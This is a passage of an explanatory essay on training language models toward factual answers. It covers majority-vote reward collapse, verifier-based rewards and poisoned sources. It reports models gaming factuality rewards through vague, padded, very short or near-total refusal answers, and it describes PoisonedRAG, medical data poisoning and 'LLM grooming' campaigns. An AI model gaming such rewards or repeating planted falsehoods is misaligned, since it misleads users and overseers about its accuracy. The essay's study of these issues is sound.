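The two papers describe different conditions, so both can be right. Wilson and colleagues used large batches of varied questions, where errors can cancel. Hwang and colleagues returned to a few questions until the model settled on an answer. Test-time training is often closer to the second case. Zuo and colleagues, for example, went through the 30 problems of AIME 2024 about 80 times. Hwang and colleagues tested only single-letter answers and small adjustments to a model, so the same law may not hold for long reasoning or larger models.

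### Attempts to prevent collapse

Some remedies change how the vote works. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the sampled answers before the vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives more weight to confident answers and holds separate votes within subgroups of samples. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to intervene while a minority of samples still give the correct answer. Yang and colleagues weight votes by confidence and reduce the influence of questions whose samples contain very few different answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

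| Remedy | Model and test | Majority vote alone | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers with tools | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, three tests | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Confidence and subgroups | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| Protecting minority answers | One of three models, four tests | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Confidence and diversity | Qwen2.5-7B, three tests | 51.6 | 53.3 |

These gains are real but small. The largest is 5.6 points on a test where each problem is worth 3.3 points, and it required two changes that each added less than a point alone. The last remedy closed only a small part of the 27-point gap between majority votes and correct answers. Checking with tools helped most on the hardest problems, where wrong majorities should be most common. Higher scores don't show that a model would survive longer training.

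Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning as well as the answer. At each step of a solution, they measure which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. A solution gets a higher reward if its steps point to its own answer early and consistently, as correct solutions tended to do. This is much closer than a vote to what coherentists mean by mutual support. With this reward, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 51.8% it reached when the reward was based on correct answers. But a solution that starts from a mistake and follows it consistently could also get a high reward.

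Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning with majority votes then improved the model, which it had failed to do before. Fine-tuning on the solutions without the reasoning didn't work. This remedy depends on outside sources, since someone had to check the answers in the fine-tuning data.

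The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers can reliably show when to stop, although this makes the method partly dependent on labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in their survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

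### Training on text written by models

A slower loop begins when people publish text written by models and developers train new models on it. Nobody rewards agreement in this loop, but rare facts can still disappear by chance.

Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 10,000 documents, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn it. Otherwise, the fact can still be lost the same way in a later generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A fact that appears in one document in 100 would almost certainly survive all ten.

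Facts that appear only once in the training data, such as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, are most at risk. Rare falsehoods disappear in the same way, so the process does not favour error. But common misconceptions are likely to survive, while the obscure sources that correct them may be lost. Real models also learn the frequencies imperfectly, and developers often set them to favour likely words, which removes rare material faster.

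Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, observed this in a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, fine-tuned the next version on that text, and repeated the process. In one example, a prompt about medieval church architecture led the ninth generation to write about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

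Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing the old data in every generation is unrealistic, because old web pages don't vanish when new ones appear. They trained small language models on children's stories. When the text each generation produced replaced the previous data, the models became steadily worse at predicting real stories. They didn't get worse when the new text was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. The researchers also proved that, in a simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its level after one generation if the data accumulate.

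Keeping the original data may not be enough. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed set of real pictures only delayed the decline of image generators, while enough new real pictures in every generation prevented it. Old data also contains nothing about later events. These experiments mostly measured how well models imitate real data, so they show how to preserve what people have written, including their mistakes.

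### How far is this the isolation objection?

A model that answers 0 to every question is like the mountaineer at the opera. It receives the questions, as she heard the music, but they don't affect its answers. Its samples agree perfectly, so this problem doesn't lower its reward.

But this model isn't coherent in BonJour's sense. Its reasoning leads to 68.4 grams but it answers 0, and a coherentist would count that contradiction against it. The collapse is therefore a strong objection to rewarding agreement but a weaker one to coherentism. Even the answer "10 cents" fails a simple check, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Coherentists have more trouble with a false rule that fits everything else the model says. Majority votes are also least reliable in that situation, when errors follow a shared pattern.

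The comparison also fails because the mountaineer and the model lose contact with the world in different ways. The mountaineer's beliefs stay the same while her surroundings change. A model trained on its own votes starts with a great deal of information from pretraining, which is why the votes are useful at first. Training then changes the model, which can earn the reward more easily by giving every question the same answer than by solving problems. The objection fits training on model-written text less well, since the later generations in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment were often incoherent as well as wrong. That case is more like a story that changes as people retell it.

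If someone pays Lewis's witnesses to agree, they have a reason to tell the same story whether or not it is true, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. Majority-vote rewards similarly reward a model for giving the same answer across samples, whether or not that answer is right. A developer who has trained a model this way can no longer rely on agreement among its answers to tell which are right.

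## How is a model trained to answer to sources, and how well does it work?

If the reward depends on something outside the model, answering 0 to every question soon stops being rewarded. The reward is then only as reliable as the outside source and the person or program that compares answers with it, and some sources can be used to settle far more questions than others.

### What each kind of source can settle

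Proof checkers settle a claim most directly, since a proof that only looks right gets no reward. But a checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone accidentally defines "prime" so that no number qualifies, a proof that every prime is even will pass. Program tests are weaker because they cover only the inputs that someone chose. A sorting program can pass on ten lists and fail on the eleventh. Neither method can check most of what people ask chatbots about, such as side effects or court rulings.

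Verified answers cover more subjects, but even a correct answer key shows only whether a model's final answer is right, not whether its reasoning was sound. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rewarding only final answers makes models less factual. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, gave truthful answers to 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions, against 53.0% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions from another test that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the reward caused the difference.

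A person or a program can check open-ended answers, such as biographies, against chosen documents, even though these answers have no answer key. But a document may not mention a claim, and the checker has to judge whether the document supports it.

Human raters can score any answer, but their ratings are the weakest evidence that it is true, because raters can only reward what seems right to them. Careful checking is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one short biography. Training on quick judgements of overall quality can make a model less accurate. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on ratings from a language model that stood in for human raters. The share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers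 rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### Supported claims and true claims

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces reinforcement learning for citations to WebGPT and GopherCite. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations for its answers. People compared the answers, and training favoured the ones they preferred. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with passages quoted word for word, so that readers could check them quickly. Many later methods replace the human raters with a program that compares the answer with the documents.

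Such a program can at best show that a source supports a claim. Suppose a city's 2015 brochure calls its tower the tallest in the country, but a taller one has opened since. A model that relies on the brochure will make a false claim that its source supports. If the model names the new tower but cites the brochure, its claim is true, but the brochure doesn't support it.

Tamo and colleagues measured truth and support separately. Models read the records of heart patients and listed likely diagnoses with reasons, and a small language model then judged whether the record supported those reasons. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 24.9% of the diagnoses were correct and supported by the record. Another 26.0% were correct even though the record apparently contradicted the reasoning. The second figure is surprisingly high, and some of these cases may be errors by the checking model.

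### A reward for avoiding contradictions

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, called binary retrieval-augmented reward, gives a response 1 if it contradicts none of the documents retrieved for it, and 0 otherwise. It works as follows:

1. Before training, collect questions from real users whose answers contain checkable facts. For each question, search the web using a reference answer and save up to ten pages. Drop the question if there are fewer than three.
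2. Have the model write several responses to the question.
3. For each response, pick the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. Give the question, response and passages to a second model, the verifier, which looks for contradictions. The verifier here was Qwen3-32B.
5. Reward the response with 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.
6. Make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point.

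Step 6 compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the two get a weight of about 1.73 and the six get about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the question has no effect on the reward part of the update.

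To limit drift, training maximises the average of

r − β log(p/p₀)

Here r is the reward, p is the model's current probability of giving a response, and p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could maximise this average perfectly, it would multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With β at 0.001, the value used for Qwen3-8B, responses with a detected contradiction would have almost no probability. The relative probabilities of the other responses would stay the same.

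This helps to explain why the model can learn when to say "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so earns 1. Suppose the starting model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and wrongly 8% of the time, and says "I don't know" the other 2%. If training removed all the wrong answers, the model would be correct 98% of the time. On an obscure question, it might start with 1% correct, 95% wrong and 4% "I don't know". Removing the wrong answers would then make it say "I don't know" 80% of the time. Real training falls well short of this ideal, and the verifier misses some errors, but the model's answers still shift in the same direction.

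The results broadly match. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B. PopQA asks short factual questions, and GPQA is the multiple-choice science test. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Wrong before | Wrong after | "I don't know" after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71.2 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20 | 18 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 49 | 44 |

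The model gave far fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer correct ones. It had not lost those facts, because its accuracy was about the same as before when the researchers told it to guess. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Training also preserved other skills, partly because Chen and colleagues stopped it if a model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The average score on these tests went from 61.6 to 62.2.

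Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models with the same kind of reward and found smaller benefits. They scored responses out of 100, combining the share of claims that web evidence supports with the number of supported claims, up to a limit. The average score over five tests rose from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B, and it fell slightly for Qwen3-4B. This score isn't directly comparable with a rate of false claims, but a model that dropped most of its false claims and kept its true ones should have scored clearly higher. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. Differences in training may explain the discrepancy, but the original result needs more independent tests.

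### Checking each step or claim

A single reward for a whole response doesn't identify which sentence was wrong, so several methods score each part separately.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, check the facts in a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Format.** The model gets +1 for setting out its response correctly and −1 otherwise.
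- **Answer.** It gets +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.
- **Facts.** It gets the share of facts in its reasoning that a collection of reference texts supports, from 0 to 1.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while the share of questions it declined rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Its correct answers stayed at about 1.7%.

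The answer part of the reward seems to explain most of this. If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 for answering and 1 for declining. Declining earns more when p is below two-thirds, as it is on nearly every SimpleQA question for a model this weak. Ren and colleagues found that the rate of wrong answers was 74.0% with the format part alone, 80.7% with the format and fact parts, and 60.7% with the format and answer parts, which is close to the full reward's result.

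Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce KnowRL and four other methods. The KnowRL developers' released model declined to answer 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because only the questions it answered were counted. Four of the researchers' own five training runs ended with the model declining almost everything.

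EvidenceRL rewards a model for reasoning that agrees with the supplied evidence. For each section of a patient's record, a small model estimates the probability that the section supports the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. The section's score is the first probability minus the second. The reward uses only the score furthest from zero, so if one section scores 0.9 and another −0.8, the contradiction is ignored. EvidenceRL also rewards correct answers and correct formatting.

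With this method, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Wrong diagnoses whose reasoning contradicted the record fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. On questions from the American bar exam, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers that were supported by the legal sources rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is within the margin of error.

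The medical results also show that a reward for support can improve a model's reasons without improving its answers. Tamo and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that combines how many of the top three diagnoses were right with how many of the patient's conditions they covered. Rewarding only correct answers and format raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy score from 37.0 to 57.5. Adding the reward for support raised the average support score from 56.4 to 77.0 but lowered the accuracy score to 54.5.

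Li and Ng adjust training sentence by sentence, using a verifier that scores each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. Training makes a supported sentence more likely even if the response earned a below-average reward, and a contradicted sentence less likely even if the response earned an above-average one. A model that always gives the same wrong answer can still learn from these scores, but it would learn nothing from a reward for correct answers alone.

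After training on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval, where a model has to tell a factual answer from an invented one, its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%, probably in large part because of the mathematics training. In a separate comparison, the method did better on HaluEval than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data.

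Luo and colleagues trained a model to judge which steps of its own reasoning are reliable. They first checked each step against the web, labelled it reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 remove or soften whatever depended on unreliable steps. The model then learned to write the labels itself and answer accordingly. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 65.6 to 69.1, and further training by a stronger model raised it to 70.6.

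These rewards treat a claim differently when the documents don't mention it, which matters for obscure facts:

| Reward from | What the verifier scores | If the documents are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The whole response | No penalty |
| Ren and colleagues | Each fact in the reasoning | Counts as unsupported |
| Tamo and colleagues | The reasoning, against each document | A middling score |
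| Li and Ng | Each sentence of the reasoning | Neutral |

### Reference texts or the model's own confidence?

Tian and colleagues compared a foundationalist kind of reward with one closer to coherentism. They sampled several responses to each prompt and used GPT-3.5 to split them into claims. The foundationalist reward was the share of a response's claims that Wikipedia supported, according to a small fact-checking model.

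In the confidence version, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This score measures how consistently the model answers the question and doesn't depend on whether the claim matches those answers. If a biography wrongly called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answered "cello" all 20 times, the false claim would get a perfect score.

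For both versions, the researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. The table gives the percentage of correct claims for models with 7 billion parameters. The starting models had already been fine-tuned on the same kinds of answers.

| Model and task | Before | Confidence | Reference texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 56.8 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 63.0 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
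| Llama 2, biographies | 70.1 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 63.5 | 70.4 | 78.3 |

Rewards based on reference texts worked better every time, but rewards based on the model's confidence did surprisingly well on biographies. Llama 2 made about two errors per biography with either reward, though it gave 17.1 correct facts with reference texts and 11.3 with confidence, compared with 12.2 before training.

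The comparison favours the reference version because FactScore, the measure of success, was also that version's training reward. Human checkers confirmed its gains, finding 58.2% of Llama 1's biographical claims correct before training and 84.6% after, but they did not check the confidence version. The confidence scores all came from Llama 1, so Llama 2 was learning from an older model's confidence. The researchers also scored a fixed set of responses only once, so the model could not keep inflating its own confidence, as happens with repeated majority votes.

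Later evidence is more favourable to agreement. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, sampled 30 responses per question and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A response gained a point for each sentence that matched another and lost one for each that didn't. They trained Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3 on the resulting preferences, and compared the results with those of FactAlign, a method that checks claims against outside sources. Training on agreement scored higher in three of four comparisons, and its average advantage over all four was 1.95 percentage points.

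This doesn't overturn the earlier result. The researchers didn't test Tian's method, which would have needed about two million calls to GPT-3.5. The gains over FactAlign came mainly from Phi-3, which also made about a third fewer claims. FactAlign may also be a weak baseline. Amatya and colleagues found that its released version scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, but the version they retrained themselves scored lower than its starting model.

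Speed is a strong argument for training without searches. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* ties the reward to the base model's existing knowledge, using checklists and scoring models prepared in advance. Computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FactScore. But *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust? (2026)* found that a model's confidence scores were better at picking out claims worth keeping when the model had a reference text.

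### How factual are models now?

The models tested in recent studies scored low, though most were small open models. Amatya and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 3.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly and declined to answer 81.2%. It was right on 18.1% of the questions it attempted.

FactBench and Factory, both from 2025, test longer answers. FactBench is based on real use of chatbots, and Factory is a harder set of prompts that people have checked. On the combined score that Luo and colleagues used, Qwen3-14B reached 78.3 on FactBench and 69.0 on Factory, but only 43.5 on biographies. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.0, 54.2 and 48.2.

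Models also give reasoning that the documents they are given don't support. In the medical test, the patient's record supported the reasoning behind 71.9% of Llama 3.3 70B's correct diagnoses and 53.3% of GPT-oss-120B's. Letting the models retrieve and critique further medical documents didn't help, and the shares were then 66.3% and 52.6%. After training with EvidenceRL, the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached 87.5%.

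None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which have probably learned many more facts. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. When Amatya and colleagues had a different model grade the same TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the grades changed.

### How models exploit these rewards

A model can earn a reward for accuracy by becoming vaguer. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore, which extracts the claims in a response and measures the share that the evidence supports. This reduced the share of false claims almost as much as their binary reward did. But the model tended to write safe generalities, and its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the binary reward.

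The binary reward can favor short responses, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a response with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 12% of the time. When β, the weight on the drift penalty, was 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

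In the reproduction study, FAITH, a method meant to make a model's answers reflect what it knows, produced the shortest answers. It relies on short reference answers, and the model trained with it wrote biographies averaging three words, compared with 274 for the original model. The share of claims supported by evidence rose slightly, from 35.1% to 37.4%, but the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 0.4.

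Rewarding detail can create the opposite problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality (2025)* uses the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that evidence supports, and R is 1 if a language model prefers the response to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and overall quality. Even with λ at zero, longer answers have an advantage. Nine supported claims out of ten give a first term of 0.82, while eighteen out of twenty give 0.86. A model can therefore gain by adding true statements that have little to do with the question, unless the last term discourages it.

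Amatya and colleagues found such padding in 36% of the biographies from a model they trained with this reward. But the rate was at least as high for the other models that wrote at length, so the reward may not have caused the padding. They also trained the model for only about a tenth as long as the original researchers did.

*Think Through Uncertainty (2026)* discourages weak claims by subtracting a fixed penalty ε from the reward for each claim. A claim with probability p of being correct then adds p − ε to the expected reward, so it raises the reward on average only if p is greater than ε. Without the penalty, even a claim with a 1% chance of being correct would raise the expected reward. The penalty does not prevent claims that are true but irrelevant.

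Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods on a common benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, and none made the model substantially more factual. Only two produced significant improvements. The reward that favours detail produced a small one, and FAITH's came from its very short answers. Both also greatly reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA. The researchers ran each method only once, often with less training than its developers used, and did not include the binary reward or Tian's methods. Their results give good reason to doubt the published gains of these five methods, but do not prove that rewards from sources can't work.

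Errors by the verifier limit all of these methods. According to *Verifying the Verifiers (2025)*, developers tend to use small fact-checking models because large ones cost too much to run throughout training. Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two people on 300 claims. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Verdicts also depend on which documents the verifier uses. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points.

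A reward that counts unsupported claims as errors can teach a model to avoid true claims that are hard to look up. If the reward instead penalises only contradictions, a model can invent a stranger's date of birth when none of the retrieved passages gives it, and still receive the full reward.

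## What goes wrong when the privileged sources are mistaken, manipulated or disputed?

Training a model to agree with its sources makes it more truthful only if the sources are right. Answer keys and reference works contain mistakes, and some web pages contain falsehoods that someone planted for models to repeat. People also disagree about which sources deserve trust, and for some questions no reliable source exists yet.

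### Errors in answer keys and reference works

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, and people then checked them. On average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and the figure was 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. On the mislabelled images, larger models tended to match the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Some labelling errors follow a pattern, which more capable models are better at learning.

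Tests for language models have similar problems. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecks questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that developers long used to compare models, and estimates that 6.5% contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, an unclear question or two correct options. In the virology section, the figure is 57%. If the key is wrong on 6% of the questions, a model that always gives the true answer scores 94%, and a model can score higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes.

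The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions published in 2025. The exam's organisers partly replicated this finding. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and chemists expect that it would be a reactive solid.

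The organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the organisers discard those and keep the other 190. Models rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all 50 faulty questions remain and make up about 21% of the test instead of 5%. Any developer who selects training questions for difficulty faces the same problem.

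Reference works are better, but they also contain errors. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. They found about four inaccuracies in the average Wikipedia article and about three in Britannica's, though Britannica rejected the study's methods. Expert consensus can also be wrong. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) found 363 articles in the New England Journal of Medicine that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or was worse. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so this 40% rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole. But a model trained on the textbooks of the time would have recommended these practices.

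### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

A model that uses retrieval can draw on the documents it receives and on what it learned in training. When the two conflict, it should follow whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model assigns 90% probability to one, and a document gives the other. If documents like this one are right 95% of the time, there is about a 68% chance that this one is right. If they are right only 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 31%. The right response therefore depends on an estimate of the document's reliability, which has to come from outside the document.

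In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how models handle such conflicts. They collected over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, together with documents containing the answers, then altered those answers, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. By the paper's headline figure, the models, which included GPT-4o, adopted the false answer in more than 60% of cases where they had answered correctly without the document. They were less likely to do so when the altered value was wildly implausible or when they had given their own answer a high probability. Both tendencies are sensible, but they offer little protection against plausible errors on subjects the model doesn't know well, and such errors can be dangerous, as when a drug dose is wrong by a factor of two.

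A document's coherence also affects whether models accept it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues first asked models a question and then gave them a passage arguing for a different answer. Earlier researchers had made such passages by swapping one name for another, which left the rest of the text inconsistent, and models often ignored them. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write a complete, coherent passage, and models usually accepted it. But when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the model's original answer, the models tended to keep that answer. A coherentist might approve, since the original answer now had more support, though the same behaviour in a person could equally be called confirmation bias.

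### Text planted for models to repeat

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in 2024. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read them, and the nonprofit suggested that the articles might be meant for the programs that collect text for language models. It called this "LLM grooming".

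NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 with 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim it asked a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a question written as if by someone who openly wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of their 450 answers, debunked it in about 48%, and gave no real answer in the rest. Six of the ten repeated a claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, in Ukraine, although it had never operated there.

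Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 questions to four chatbots from locations in Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They think chatbots cite the network mainly when there is a data void, meaning that reliable outlets have published little or nothing on the subject. If they are right, the network benefits from gaps in the record and has not changed what models generally believe.

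The two studies measured different things. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, and one in three of its questions came from a user trying to spread them, so its 33% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter these falsehoods. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that across 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of their answers. The rate rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for malicious ones. This difference suggests that users who already suspect something are more likely to get a source that agrees with them, though a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

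A data void is easy to exploit. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Nobody else had written on the subject, so no other page contradicted Germain.

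Planted text can mislead a model even when reliable pages exist. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false passages for each chosen question to a collection of millions of texts. In the simplest version, each passage began with the question, so that the search system would rank it highly, and continued with text supporting the attacker's answer. The model gave that answer about 90% of the time. Counting sources would not have helped, because the five passages agreed with one another and the model saw few or no true passages.

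An attacker can also corrupt a model's pretraining data. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. The model produced about 5% more harmful medical content, but its scores on standard medical tests were unaffected, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the attack. Checking the model's output against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content, but this defence works only for subjects in which someone maintains such a database.

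### Grok's owner and Grok's encyclopaedia

In July 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this by asking, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza, and answered "Israel". The Associated Press and other news organisations reported similar behaviour.

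Willison found nothing in Grok's published instructions telling it to consult Musk, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. The instructions did tell Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer without searching for Musk's views. xAI offered much the same explanation a few days later. The company said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the instructions to tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

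If that explanation is correct, Grok inferred that Musk was a privileged source from facts about who had made it, without anyone having chosen him as one. This shows how a source's authority can depend on other beliefs. Users discovered the inference only because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned its owner's opinions in training could have given the same one-word answer without any sign of its origin.

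In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written mostly by Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis, researchers at Cornell Tech, found that many of its articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. The others relied more heavily on sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. They found 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, had cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, mostly on obscure subjects like the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force. In one answer, GPT-5.2 repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be false. It didn't cite Grokipedia when asked directly about widely publicised falsehoods, such as those about the attack on the US Capitol. Claude had also cited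 Grokipedia on some subjects. OpenAI replied that its search tool aims to draw on a broad range of sources and viewpoints.

Grokipedia was still a minor source. The marketing company Ahrefs analyzed 13.6 million prompts and found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in about 263,000 answers and Wikipedia in 2.9 million, *The Verge* reported. But the Grokipedia citations appeared mostly on obscure subjects, where readers are least able to spot a mistake. They also resemble the loop in which models learn from text written by models. A reader who checks ChatGPT's answer against its source may be comparing one model's output with another's.

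### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about evidence

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning rather than on a list of authorities, even where this is in tension with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should be more sceptical of unreliable websites than of a well-established programming tool. On questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, Claude should present the views fairly and generally not volunteer its own. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly.

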